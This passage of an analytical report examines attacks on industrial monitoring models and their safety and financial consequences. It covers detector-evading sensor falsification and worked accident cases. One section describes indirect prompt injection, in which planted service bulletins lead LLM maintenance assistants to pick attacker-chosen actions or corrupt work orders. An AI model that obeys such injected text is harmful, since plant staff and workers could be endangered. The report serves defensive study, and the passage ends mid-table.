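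The attacker could rescale a channel and add an offset to it:

y′ = (1 + a)·y + s·β

Here y is the true signal, a is the false gain, β is the false offset and s is the channel's normal spread. Chebolu and colleagues recalculated every average, peak and other summary statistic from the altered signal, so the statistics were always consistent with each other.

They then defined a visibility margin, the least evidence that an attack must leave in the detector per unit of harm to the maintenance estimate:

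Γ = smallest value of ‖J·b‖ among all attacks b with u·b = 1

The list b holds the attacker's gains and offsets. The list u holds the effect of each on the maintenance estimate, and the matrix J holds their effects on the detector's standardised residuals. If every harmful change leaves some evidence, the margin is

Γ² = 1 / (uᵀA⁺u), with A = JᵀJ

where A⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of A, a form of inverse that exists even when A has no ordinary one. If some harmful change leaves the residuals as they were, the margin is zero.

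Suppose an attacker can shift a pressure reading and a temperature reading, and one unit of either makes a pump look one unit healthier. The detector has a separate residual for each reading. The pressure residual changes by 1 per unit of shift, and the temperature residual by only 0.1. Then uᵀA⁺u = 1/1² + 1/0.1² = 101, and the margin Γ is about 0.1. The attack that changes the residuals least puts 99% of the shift on the temperature. If the pump's health estimate depended on pressure alone, Γ would be 1, and the same false improvement would change the residuals ten times as much.

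On the rig's data, a PCA detector with eight residuals had a false-alarm rate of 3.2% and flagged 82.8% of random corruptions of a single channel. Chebolu and colleagues then paired combinations of one to four channels with each component estimate. In 64.7% of these pairs, the detector was blind to first order, meaning a small enough harmful change could leave its residuals almost unchanged.

The two percentages apply to different attackers, one who corrupts a single channel at random and one who can coordinate changes to up to four. An attacker can adjust the gain and offset of each channel, so four channels allow eight adjustments, as many as the detector has residuals. At least 98.9% of the pairs were blind with four residuals or fewer, and none were with all 85. Keeping more residuals can therefore eliminate exact blind spots, although some harmful changes may still leave very little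 evidence.

The margin also depends on which component's estimate the attacker wants to falsify. With the same detector watching the same two sensors, one for temperature and one for vibration, the margin was about 450 times as large for the cooler as for the accumulator.

To test the margin in practice, the researchers counted falsely reassuring errors, in which a component looked healthier than it was. Attacks designed with the margin caused these errors in 11.9–16.9% of cases, depending on how the researchers split the data, compared with 5.1–7.3% for attacks designed only to avoid the detector. These rates include attacks that raised an alarm. When only errors without an alarm were counted, the margin-based attack still did better on four of the five splits, mainly when the changes were small. Attacks that followed the maintenance model's gradient and ignored the detector caused the most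 errors, but they set off an alarm at least 94.8% of the time.

Defenders can use the margin to decide which sensors to check first. In 94 of 680 test cases, a falsely reassuring error could occur without an alarm. Checking cases in order of margin found a median of four such failures in the first ten checks, while checking in random order found none. But checking them by how strongly the sensors affect the maintenance estimate, which is a simpler ranking, also found four. Across all cases and attacks, the margin correlated only weakly with actual harm (−0.075), so it can't serve as a probability of failure.

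The main tests assumed a white-box attacker who knew both the maintenance model and the detector. When Chebolu and colleagues calculated attacks on substitute models of the same design, the median harm was between 0.058 and 0.156, compared with 0.155 for full knowledge. With a substitute of a different design, it was 0.089. An attacker therefore does not need the model's exact weights, but all the substitutes were trained on data from the same rig. Chebolu and colleagues did not test a fully black-box attacker or physical interference with the sensors.

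### Disturbing the sensor itself

A physical disturbance can make an uncompromised sensor send a misleading reading. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the reading is already wrong when it leaves the sensor.

A temperature sensor measures its own temperature, which depends on its contact with the machine and on the surrounding air. Suppose a bearing housing is at 80 °C and the air is at 20 °C. If a poorly seated sensor's temperature depends 90% on the housing and 10% on the air, it reads 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74 °C. A nearby heat source would raise the reading, and strong electrical interference can shift the small voltages in a sensor's wiring.

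A loosely mounted vibration sensor picks up fast vibrations poorly, and early bearing damage often shows up in those vibrations. Loud sound can also shake the tiny moving parts inside some sensors, especially near their natural frequency. Sampling can then make the resulting signal look like a slower vibration. An instrument that takes 1,000 readings a second without a suitable filter can't distinguish a vibration at 1,010 cycles per second from one at 10.

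Most of these disturbances add heat, vibration or noise, which tends to make a machine look worse. To make a failing machine look healthy, an intruder usually has to remove part of the signal, as a loose mounting or poor contact does. The intruder would have to get close to each machine and could not control the reading precisely. Mode and colleagues consider physical access laborious and regard data links and processing software as easier targets. Loose sensors are a common maintenance problem, so a plant that finds one has little reason to suspect an attack.

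### Maintenance assistants built on language models

Some newer maintenance systems use a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, to combine predictions with written records. *PHM-Bench* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes early products and prototypes for fault diagnosis, life prediction and maintenance decisions. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (Zhou and Patel, 2026) describes an assistant built at IBM that analyses years of work orders, alerts and anomalies from 11 chillers. The assistant writes and runs its own code to answer questions and recommends new work orders. Another assistant, described in *Prescriptive Agents based on RAG for Automated Maintenance (PARAM)* by Harbola (2025), searches maintenance manuals and the web.

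Many people can write text that ends up in these systems, including technicians, contractors, suppliers and website owners. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it looks up as one stream of text, and may treat a sentence in a document as a command. This is called indirect prompt injection. For example, an attacker could write a false service bulletin that calls for replacing a machine immediately or delaying its maintenance. The attacker can do this without using gradients or altering any sensor reading.

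Arunkumar and colleagues tested this on an assistant that received a life prediction for a simulated jet engine, looked up passages from a collection of manuals, and chose between immediate maintenance, inspection and no action. They added 200 malicious passages to the collection. The assistant used Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model that anyone can download. It made the attacker's choice in 39% of attacked cases when its instructions had no explicit decision rule, and in 29% when they included one. Across five such models with the rule, the share ranged from 1% to 31%.

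These rates combine attempts to force, delay and reprioritise work, so the share of failing machines that the attack would have hidden is unknown. The researchers also generated the malicious passages from templates, and a determined attacker might write more persuasive text. They tested no large commercial model, and a stronger model might resist the attack better.

Even without an attack, the five models broke the decision rule in 41% to 65% of their first answers, mostly by recommending an inspection when the rule called for immediate maintenance or no action. Phi-4-14B, the model the attack fooled least often, never chose "no action" when the rule called for it. It may have been fooled less often partly because it tends to recommend inspections whatever the documents contain.

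Malicious text can corrupt a work order even if the urgency is right, so a crew could arrive at a failing pump with the wrong bearing. In a separate test, passages designed to change the part number, the technician's qualification or the time slot succeeded in 76% of cases without the decision rule and 18% with it.

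## Could a misled model lead to a release, fire or explosion?

A misled monitoring model could contribute to a release, fire or explosion, but it is very unlikely to cause one by itself. The model's error becomes dangerous only if something is wrong with the process, people or controllers act on the error, and the safeguards that don't use the model also fail.

### From a wrong output to an accident

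The table sets out the chain of events and what could break it at each step.

| Step | What must be true | What could break the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A dangerous disturbance arises by itself, or an attacker causes it | The controllers correct it |
| Wrong output | The model hides the disturbance or gives it the wrong name | Another alarm or instrument reveals it |
| Human response | Staff rely on the model and act too late or wrongly | Someone checks the equipment or a second reading |
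| Remaining layers | The safety instrumented system and the relief devices both fail to prevent harm | Either one works as intended |
| Release | A harmful amount of material escapes | Containment holds it |
| Harm | The material ignites or reaches people | There is no ignition source, or nobody is nearby |

A misled model can do harm by delaying the operators' response. Suppose a cooling valve sticks and the reactor will reach the safety system's trip limit in 40 minutes. The operators need 15 minutes to find and free the valve. A working anomaly detector raises an alarm after 5 minutes, which leaves them 35. If a stealthy attack prevents that alarm, the ordinary high-temperature alarm still sounds after 30 minutes, but the operators then have only 10. A wrong diagnosis could have the same effect. If the operators responded to the first alarm by spending 25 minutes checking the water supply,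 they would also have 10 minutes left for the valve.

A misled model can cause an accident in fewer steps when it is a soft sensor that feeds a controller. A false estimate can make the controller move a valve to correct an error that doesn't exist, which disturbs the process while the display still shows it on target. A needless shutdown after a false alarm also carries a risk, because restarting puts equipment through unusual conditions.

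### What each layer is worth

Engineers estimate the risk of such a chain with layer of protection analysis. As AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes it, the method combines the frequency of the initiating event with each layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the layer doesn't work when the plant needs it:

accident frequency = disturbance frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × PFD₃

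A hypothetical plant has a dangerous disturbance once every ten years. Its operators fail to correct one in ten of these disturbances, and its safety instrumented system and relief valve each fail once in a hundred demands.

| Situation | Calculation | Chance of a release |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
| Misled model, operators never respond in time | 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 a year |
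| The same, but for one month only | (0.1 / 12) × 1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 1 in 1,200,000 for that month |
| Attacker also causes the disturbance | 1 × 1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 per attack |

If a misled model kept operators from responding at all, their failure rate would rise from 0.1 to 1, making a release ten times as likely. This is the worst case for this layer, since operators usually have other alarms and readings. If their failure rate rose to 0.3 instead, a release would be three times as likely.

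An attacker who only hides faults has to wait for one to happen. In this example, an attacker who also causes the disturbance is about 120 times as likely to produce a release as one who hides faults for a month. A release becomes a fire only if it ignites. If one release in ten ignited, the chance of a fire would be a tenth of each figure in the table.

The last row gives a chance per attack, and turning it into a yearly risk would require knowing how often such attacks happen. Parker, Wu and Christofides, in *Cybersecurity in Process Control, Operations, and Supply Chain*, cite 77 reported cybersecurity incidents in critical infrastructure, including the process industry, between 2000 and 2019. That count can't provide the rate because it covers several industries, leaves out unreported attacks and doesn't give the number of plants at risk.

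All these calculations multiply the failure probabilities, which is correct only if the layers fail independently.

### When a model schedules the safety tests

A predictive-maintenance model can weaken a safety layer without anyone touching that layer. A fault that would stop a shutdown valve from closing stays hidden until somebody tests the valve or an emergency occurs. If such faults arise at a rate λ and tests take place at intervals T, the chance of a fault in one interval is about λT. On average, the fault occurs halfway through and stays hidden for half the interval. The share of time for which the valve would fail is therefore

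PFD ≈ λT / 2

The UK Health and Safety Executive's *Partial Proof Testing Example* describes a valve that develops 0.016 dangerous faults a year and is tested every four years. Its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is therefore 0.016 × 4 / 2 = 0.032. If the plant relied on a misled model and extended the test interval to eight years, the PFD would double to 0.064.

The effects multiply if the same model influences several test dates. In the invented plant, doubling the test intervals of both the safety system and the relief valve would raise each PFD from 0.01 to 0.02 and make a release four times as likely. If the operators' response failed too, a release would be forty times as likely as it was originally, with a chance of 1 in 25,000 a year.

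Even these figures are slightly too low if the plant tests both layers during the same shutdown. Both are then most likely to have failed just before the next shutdown, so their failures tend to overlap. For two devices with the same fault rate λ, tested together at intervals of T, Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* gives an average probability of (λT)²/3 that both have failed. Multiplying the separate averages gives (λT)²/4, so the true figure is a third higher.

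More frequent testing helps only with the faults that the test can find. In HSE's illustration, moving the valve partway every three months reveals faults that make up 0.009 of the 0.016 a year. The others still wait four years for a full test:

PFD ≈ 0.009 × 0.25 / 2 + 0.007 × 4 / 2 ≈ 0.015

Almost all of the remaining risk comes from faults that the partial test misses, such as a valve that moves but doesn't close fully. A maintenance model trained only on partial tests would miss the same faults. Its output could correctly show that the valve moves freely and still give a false impression that the valve is ready for an emergency.

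### A simulated reactor passes its pressure limit

The clearest published example of false readings driving a chemical reactor past a safety limit is a simulation. Ghafouri and colleagues, who developed the stealthy attack on detectors that predict each sensor from the others, also fed false sensor data to the Tennessee Eastman controllers in one simulated run. Two hours after the attack began, the reactor pressure passed 3,000 kPa, which they describe as unsafe and capable of causing an explosion.

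It is unclear whether this attack would have escaped a detector. In the general set-up, the attacker solves the optimisation problem that keeps residuals below their thresholds. But the paper describes the pressure run before it introduces the trained detectors, and it gives no thresholds, residuals or list of altered sensors for that run. In the later tests with detectors, Ghafouri and colleagues measure how far an attacker can shift a reading, not how the shift affects the true pressure. The paper therefore shows separately that false readings can push the simulated reactor past its limit and that an attacker can hide false readings, but it doesn't establish that one attack did both.

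The simulation also leaves out most of what would protect a real reactor. It has no operator, relief valve or separate safety system with its own pressure sensor. It doesn't model the vessel's strength either, so it can't predict an explosion. If a safety system enforced the original simulator's shutdown limit of 3,000 kPa, the same event would result only in lost production.

If the run started from the simulator's base case of 2,705 kPa, the pressure rose by about 2.5 kPa a minute on average. At that rate, an operator with one trustworthy pressure gauge would have plenty of time to intervene, but an operator who saw only the falsified readings might have no reason to act.

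### Texas City, 2005

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 shows what can happen when plant staff trust a false reading. Faulty instruments misled the operators in much the same way as a stealthy attack might, although neither an attacker nor a learned model caused the explosion.

Workers were restarting a unit after maintenance, including a 52-metre distillation tower that separated a flammable liquid into lighter and heavier parts. The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that the workers pumped liquid into the tower for more than three hours without removing any, contrary to the start-up procedure. The level instrument measured only the bottom few metres, and its reading fell while the tower filled.

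| Time | Level on the display | Level calculated after the accident |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 13:04 | 2.4 m | 48 m |

Technicians had not calibrated the instrument for this liquid's density at its operating temperature. Once liquid covered the instrument completely, the reading no longer followed the level. It probably drifted down because the liquid became less dense as it warmed. The control-room operator was used to seeing the level drop during heating and accepted the reading.

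The backups failed as well. Worn parts had jammed a separate high-level alarm, and the tower's sight glass had been too dirty to read for years. A flow meter showed about 4,100 barrels a day leaving the tower when the true flow was probably zero.

Even so, the false readings contradicted each other. With 20,000 barrels a day going in and 4,100 apparently coming out, the tower should have gained about 105 cubic metres of liquid an hour, yet the displayed level was falling. The operator's screen showed the flow out of the unit but not the flow into it. A monitoring model that compared both flows with the level could have exposed the error, but one that received only the level and the outflow would have lacked the inflow reading, just as the operator's screen did.

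When the pressure rose at 12:41, the crew blamed overheating, which had happened in earlier start-ups. They vented some gas and reduced the heating but kept pumping liquid in. They didn't begin to drain the tower until just before 13:00. Draining it was sensible, but they started so late that the liquid leaving the tower was hot enough to warm the incoming liquid through a heat exchanger, which helped the tower boil over.

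At 13:14, three relief valves opened for about six minutes and released about 196,500 litres into a drum. The drum's stack was open to the air and had no flare to burn off escaping vapour safely. Liquid shot out of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180. Everyone who died was in or near work trailers, some as close as 37 metres to the drum.

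A relief valve can therefore open as designed and still not prevent an accident. The invented PFD of 0.01 for relief makes sense only if it includes the chance that the escaping material ends up somewhere dangerous.

The CSB found that, besides the instruments, safety failings at every level of the company contributed to the disaster, including cost-cutting and years of ignored warnings. It cautioned against blaming individual operators. Better readings might have interrupted this sequence of events, but the open stack and the trailers beside it would still have been there.

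### Buncefield, 2005

Nine months later, a stuck gauge led to an explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. The COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major accident hazards, published the official account, *Buncefield*.

A six-million-litre tank was filling with petrol overnight. At 03:05 the displayed level stopped rising, although petrol kept flowing in. Staff normally relied on the gauge's three high-level alarms to know when a tank was nearly full, but none could sound because all three used the same stuck reading.

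The tank also had an independent switch that should have stopped the flow. The switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, but the installers thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering and had not fitted it. After a test, the lever could stay or fall into a position that disabled the switch. The formula λT/2 assumes that a test leaves the device working, but at Buncefield a test could disable the switch, so testing more often would not have made the tank safer.

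Petrol began to overflow at 05:37, about two and a half hours after the gauge stuck. The vapour cloud spread to a diameter of about 360 metres. Someone pressed the fire alarm at 06:01, which started a firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. By then, more than 250,000 litres had escaped. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, partly because the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet early on a Sunday.

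The gauge had stuck 14 times in a little over three months. Staff sometimes freed it by raising it and letting it settle again, and they didn't always record the fault. A monitoring model trained on those records might have learned that a flat reading during filling was normal, as can happen when a detector is trained on contaminated historical data.

Comparing the intended movement of the tank's level with the actual one could have helped. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the gauging system could do this, but the function does not appear to have been set up correctly for this tank. The supervisors also had no direct measurement of the flow from two of the three pipelines that supplied the site, and a learned model would have needed that measurement too. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline filling the tank rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an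 hour without the supervisors' knowledge.

### Triton, 2017

Texas City and Buncefield were accidents, but the Triton intrusion shows that attackers can deliberately reach a safety system. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* (2022) summarises an indictment over the attack, which targeted a refinery outside the United States between May and September 2017. Hart Energy reports that the British government placed the refinery in Saudi Arabia and that earlier accounts had identified it as the Petro Rabigh complex.

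The indictment alleges that the attackers installed malicious software on the refinery's safety system. They allegedly designed it to let the plant run unsafely while everything appeared normal. Instead, the software caused a fault, and the safety system automatically shut the refinery down twice. The allegations are against a named defendant, and the Department of Justice's account includes no court ruling on them.

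The shutdowns caused lost production, but not the physical damage that the attackers allegedly wanted to be able to cause. They also show the value of a safety system that stops the process when it detects a fault in itself. But the intrusion undermines the usual way of estimating such a system's reliability. A PFD of 0.01 based on fault rates and test intervals accounts for random breakdowns but not for the chance that somebody deliberately interferes with the system.

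Neither the indictment summary nor the reports on the attack mention a misled machine-learning model. Triton is evidence that a capable attacker can reach a safety layer meant to work independently of the monitoring models, but it doesn't show how likely an attacker is to compromise both that layer and the models.

### How independent are the safeguards?

The argument that the danger is small depends on the safeguards that don't use the model. A safety system with its own sensors can trip the plant whatever an anomaly detector reports, and a spring-loaded relief valve has no software to attack. In the invented plant, these two layers stop 9,999 out of 10,000 attacks that have already caused a disturbance and misled the operators. How far this applies to a real plant depends on what the layers have in common.

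Engineers call the failure of several components for one shared reason a common-cause failure. They already allow for it when they use duplicate sensors. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a safety function with three sensors that works as long as two of them do. If a share β of all dangerous faults disables the three together, then

PFD ≈ [(1 − β)λT]² + βλT / 2

The first term covers separate faults and the second covers shared ones. With one dangerous fault per million hours, a yearly test and β = 10%, separate faults contribute about 0.00006 and shared faults about 0.00044. Shared faults account for about 87% of the total, although they make up a tenth of all faults. A fourth identical sensor would barely reduce the total, because the shared faults would disable it too.

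An attacker can deliberately look for such a shared weakness. In *Cybersecurity Risks to Automated Safeguards*, exida, a consultancy that specialises in safety systems, warns that an intruder could compromise several automated layers through a single point of entry. Suppose that, in the invented plant, the intrusion that misleads the model has a one-in-ten chance of also disabling the safety system. That system's failure probability rises from 0.01 to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, and the chance of a release rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900 per attack. The shared network now contributes far more to the risk than the safety system's hardware does.

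Shared sensors can be worse. If the safety system, the controller and the monitoring model all used the same pressure transmitter, falsifying its signal could mislead all three. Only the relief valve would remain, and the chance per attack would be 1 in 100. De Salis therefore argues in *CYBER and IEC61511* that plants need several safeguards of different types. A mechanical relief valve is valuable against a digital attack because it works differently from the layers before it, as long as the plant maintains it and it discharges to a safe place.

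Some safeguards included in a plant's design are out of service. Plants bypass safety functions during tests and repairs, and a bypass of just three days a year adds about 0.008 to the probability of failure on demand (PFD), nearly doubling a design value of 0.01. At Buncefield, another busy petrol tank operated for at least nine months without a working independent switch. A misled model could make a bypass more likely. If its output indicated normal conditions while a safety sensor correctly indicated danger, staff might conclude that the sensor was faulty and bypass it.

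The most direct dependence is between the model and the people who use it. Primatech, another consultancy, explains that engineers should count only one layer when the same cause can defeat two. Suppose an analysis counts the model's alarm and the operators' response as separate layers, each with a PFD of 0.1, and so calculates that together they reduce the risk a hundredfold. If the operators act only when the alarm sounds, misleading the model defeats both layers, and the risk is a hundred times what the analysis predicted.

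People can also come to depend on an instrument without including it in any calculation. The Buncefield regulators found that staff depended more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was disabled. At Texas City, a safety review had cited the level instrument and its alarm as reasons to dismiss the possibility of overfilling. Plant staff could make the same mistake with a monitoring model that had worked well for years, for example by cutting back inspection rounds because the model had found every recent fault.

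Independent safeguards also protect better against some hazards than others. A pressure trip and a relief valve can stop a vessel from bursting, but neither can stop a leak from a pump whose worn seal fails at normal pressure. A misled maintenance model can cause such a leak by delaying the seal's repair. The consequences then depend on how quickly staff notice the leak and isolate the pump, and on whether the fluid reaches a flame or spark. For this kind of failure, the calculation with two strong layers after the operator would be far too optimistic.

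## What financial losses could such attacks cause?

An attack that makes a monitoring model give wrong results can cost a plant money. Staff may stop a healthy process, replace sound parts, or run the plant in a way that wastes feedstock and energy. Even working safety systems don't prevent most of these losses, because the process stays within its safety limits.

### Needless shutdowns and mistimed repairs

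Consider a plant that loses $500,000 for each day it stands idle. If false alarms cause four needless shutdowns a year and each lasts three days, the annual loss is

4 × 3 × $500,000 = $6,000,000

All these figures are invented. The loss would be smaller if the plant could sell from stock and make up the lost production later, and larger if restarting used a lot of fuel or produced material that customers wouldn't accept. The number of shutdowns is the most doubtful figure, because a monitoring model usually only advises staff. After one or two stops in which inspectors found nothing wrong, staff would probably want other evidence before agreeing to a third.

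The cost of a false prediction of machine life depends on whether the prediction is too short or too long. Suppose a pump seal costs $20,000 to replace and lasts five years, and a day of stopped production costs the plant $500,000. If a prediction is too short and the plant replaces the seal after three years, it wastes two-fifths of the seal's life, or $8,000. A prediction that is too long could let the seal fail, and the plant would lose $500,000 if production stopped for a day. A spare pump would avoid most of that loss.

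### How a biased soft sensor wastes money

Attackers could also cause losses less visibly by targeting soft sensors. *Approximated Orthogonal Projection Unit* (2024) describes a refinery column that removes butane from a heavier liquid. The analyser that measures the leftover butane is on another column downstream, so its results arrive late. A soft sensor therefore estimates the butane content from seven other measurements.

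Suppose an attacker adds a bias b to such an estimate, so that ŷ = y + b, where y is the true content. A controller that holds the estimate at its setpoint then holds the true content at

y = setpoint − b

Suppose customers accept up to 2.0% butane and the setpoint is 1.8%. If the estimate is 0.3 percentage points too low, the true content settles at 2.1% and the product fails its specification, while the display still shows 1.8%. At 50 tonnes an hour, a laboratory result that arrives four hours later leaves 200 tonnes to reprocess. At $100 a tonne, that costs $20,000.

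If the estimate is 0.3 points too high, the true content settles at 1.5%. The product is then purer than it needs to be, and the column uses more steam. Two extra tonnes of steam an hour at $30 a tonne cost $480,000 over 8,000 hours of operation. Customers would not complain, and staff would notice the bias only if they compared laboratory results with the estimate. A plant that corrects its soft sensor after every laboratory sample would soon stop the loss, unless the attacker kept adjusting the bias.

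Such a comparison isn't always possible. In sulphur recovery units, which clean acid gas before its release, the gases often damage the analysers, which staff then have to remove for maintenance. During that time, the soft sensor may be the only source of information about composition.

Plants also have a financial reason to operate close to the specification. *Control of an Industrial Distillation Column Using a Hybrid Model*, by Elsheikh, Ortmanns and colleagues, combines a neural-network soft sensor with a controller designed to meet product specifications with as few resources as possible. When a plant runs closer to its specification limit, a smaller bias is enough to push the product out of specification.

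### Published attacks on soft sensors

A soft sensor outputs a numerical estimate rather than a label, so an attacker chooses how far to shift it. A larger error does more damage but is easier to notice.

*Adversarial Robustness Enhancement for Deep Learning-Based Soft Sensors* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied a soft sensor for growing silicon crystals. The sensor estimates the ratio of the crystal's pulling speed to the temperature gradient where the crystal solidifies, and this ratio affects the number of defects. *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* (Wong, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) attacked a network that estimates how much fuel enters a vehicle engine. *A Physics-Aware Latent Diffusion Framework for Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations* (Nikolakis and Catti, 2026) tested a classifier that predicts whether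 a hot-formed steel bar is defective. All three studies altered recorded data and did not attack a running process.

| Study | Model | Largest change to the inputs | Result on normal data | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Network with five hidden layers, silicon crystals | 5% of each input's scaled range | Mean error 0.0012 | Mean error 0.0031 |
| Wong and colleagues | Network with one hidden layer, engine fuel | 1% for one sensor, 0.1% for the other | Mean relative error 6.6% | Mean relative error 43.9% |
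| Nikolakis and Catti | LSTM classifier, steel bars | 1–3% of each sensor's range, plus ordinary disturbances | Accuracy 93.5% | Accuracy 61.0% |

The changes to the engine data were no larger than the sensors' ordinary noise. Random noise of the same size raised the error only to 8.8%, so the damage came from the direction of the changes. Wong and colleagues also calculated that no change within these limits could cause an error above 45.6%, so their attack was close to the strongest possible. The relative error was greatest for small quantities of fuel, at 119% in the lowest fifth of the range compared with 15% in the highest. A soft sensor that estimates a trace impurity could have the same weakness.

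In the silicon study, the attacker had no access to the soft sensor and calculated the changes on a substitute model. The attack moved the estimate towards the output of a physics-based model, which operators might use as a check. On average, the false estimates were within 0.0002 of that output. The error of 0.0031 is therefore roughly the physics-based model's own error, and a more accurate physical model would have limited the attack to a smaller error. An older attack that did not aim for the physics-based model's output raised the error to 0.0114, but Guo and colleagues consider it impractical because it shifts the output so visibly.

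That older attack appears to come from *Adversarial Attacks on Neural-Network-Based Soft Sensors* (2022), which warns that false estimates could cause technicians to take the wrong action. Guo and colleagues report that an experiment on ammonia-synthesis data produced estimates that might lead staff to cut the feed or lower the reaction temperature unnecessarily.

In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Soft Sensors*, Guo, Li and colleagues found a similar trade-off with a soft sensor for the heat-induced bending of a rotor. Four kinds of small attack raised its mean error by only 8% to 36%, while a detector identified larger attacks with more than 98% accuracy.

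Checking whether an estimate looks unusual is not enough to catch these attacks. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* reports tests on nuclear simulation models in which changing one input shifted the output five to eight times as much in relative terms. Every successful single-input attack still produced outputs within three standard deviations of normal, a common limit for such checks.

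The steel study comes closest to measuring a commercial loss. The share of bars that passed inspection the first time fell from 97.0% to 88.2%. On a line that makes 1,500 bars a day, that would send about 130 more bars a day to reheating or manual inspection. But the reported figures are hard to reconcile. About 91% of the bars were sound, and the model wrongly rejected 9.6% of those under attack. Even if it had also missed every defective bar, its accuracy would have been about 82%, not the reported 61%. The researchers may have calculated the figures on different mixes of bars. They also added sensor glitches and calibration errors to the attacks, so the attacks may not have caused the whole loss.

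### Higher operating costs in a simulated plant

What would a false composition value cost if a controller acted on it? Tuptuk and Hailes (2020), in *Identifying Vulnerabilities of Industrial Control Systems using Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimisation*, measured this on the Tennessee Eastman simulator, which calculates operating cost as

cost = purge losses + product-stream losses + compressor work + steam

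The purge is gas that the plant bleeds off to stop unwanted substances building up, and it carries away some valuable feedstock. Over 72 simulated hours, normal operation cost $8,208 on average. An attack that held one composition reading at the highest value seen in normal operation raised the cost to about $20,400 and shut the plant down about 66 hours after it began. Falsifying a different reading raised the cost to about $24,500 without causing a shutdown in any of 500 runs.

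Freezing the composition reading at its last true value cost much less, about $9,800 on average. This is consistent with *Understanding the physical and economic consequences of attacks on control systems*, which found that blocking signals has little effect on a reactor in a steady state.

These totals measure waste and leave out lost sales. Single-signal attacks that stopped the simulated plant within an hour had total costs below $420 by this formula, because a stopped plant uses no steam or feedstock. The simulation also had no staff who might have investigated the rising costs during almost three days of attack.

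Tuptuk and Hailes sent the false readings directly to the controllers, without using a soft sensor. A soft sensor that gave a controller the same false value would have the same effect, but an attacker would first have to find changes to the soft sensor's inputs that produced that value.

Some researchers have designed attacks to cause this kind of slow loss. *A Dynamic Games Approach to Proactive Defense Strategies against Advanced Persistent Threats* (2019) considers an attacker who lowers a simulated plant's efficiency without triggering an alarm or a shutdown. *Rocking the pocket book* uses a simulated vinyl acetate plant to show how lasting economic damage could pass for ordinary production loss. According to the same paper, controlling a signal doesn't give an attacker control over the process, because physics and built-in safety measures can interfere.

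### False alarms and the loss of trust

False alarms can be easier to cause than missed faults. In Habibollahi Najaf Abadi's bearing tests, for example, the attack made a classifier label most normal samples as faulty but hid almost no real faults. Even if it doesn't lead to a shutdown, each false alarm takes time to investigate and makes the next alarm less believable.

Suppose a detector raises five alarms a month, two for genuine faults and three false, so 40% of its alarms are genuine. If an attacker adds one false alarm a day, only 2 of 35 are genuine, or about 6%. People respond less often to alarms that are less reliable. In a laboratory experiment published in 1995, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton found that most participants responded to alarms about as often as they expected them to be genuine.

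One extra alarm a day would damage the credibility of the monitor that raises it, but would hardly add to an operator's workload. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, advises in its guide to alarm systems that operators should receive fewer than one alarm every ten minutes on average, which still allows more than 100 a day.

A flood of alarms creates a different problem because operators don't have time to judge each one. In the 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, which injured 26 people, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The UK Health and Safety Executive found that there were too many alarms and that the plant had prioritised them poorly. The accident involved no attack or learned model, but it shows how real warnings can get lost among less important ones.

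An economic attack can make a later safety failure more likely by leading staff to ignore a detector, raise its threshold or switch it off. An attacker then no longer needs a stealthy attack to hide a fault. However, a monitor that staff have knowingly switched off may be less dangerous than one they wrongly trust, as long as they return to inspection rounds and manual checks.

Losing trust in a model can also cost money, because the plant may need to take more laboratory samples, return to calendar-based maintenance, or keep its product further from the specification limit. In the butane example, operators who no longer trusted the soft sensor might lower the setpoint from 1.8% to 1.6%. If steam use rose in proportion, this would cost about $320,000 a year until they trusted the sensor again.

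### What cyberattacks have cost industrial companies

No company has separately reported the cost of an attack on a monitoring model, but several manufacturers have reported the cost of other cyberattacks. The figures below come from the financial reports of the drug maker Merck, the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro, the household products maker Clorox and the car maker Jaguar Land Rover.

| Company | Attack | Cost the company reported |
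|---|---|---|
| Merck | June 2017 | About $260 million in lost sales and $285 million in expenses, after insurance payments, in 2017 |
| Norsk Hydro | March 2019 | 550–650 million Norwegian kroner in the first half of 2019 (roughly $65–75 million) |
| Clorox | August 2023 | About $49 million in expenses by the end of 2023, not counting lost sales |
| Jaguar Land Rover | August–September 2025 | £196 million in exceptional costs in the quarter to September 2025 |

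These attacks disrupted the companies' business and factory computer systems but did not target monitoring models. The hypothetical loss of $6 million a year is about an eighth of Clorox's expenses from the attack and less than a tenth of Norsk Hydro's loss, but it is for a single plant, while the reported costs cover whole companies.

The comparison is also skewed towards large, obvious attacks, because companies rarely publish the cost of small incidents. If a biased soft sensor wasted $480,000 of steam a year, the loss might appear in the accounts only as a high energy bill. Such attacks may therefore have happened without being reported, but the lack of reported losses is no reason to assume that they have.

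## How realistic are these attacks against a working plant?

In most experiments, the attacker could already change enough readings, knew the process and the model, and had time. An intruder at a working plant would first have to gain these advantages.

### What an attacker needs

The table compares what researchers assumed in each kind of experiment.

| Kind of attack | Readings the attacker could change | What the attacker knew | Time |
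|---|---|---|---|
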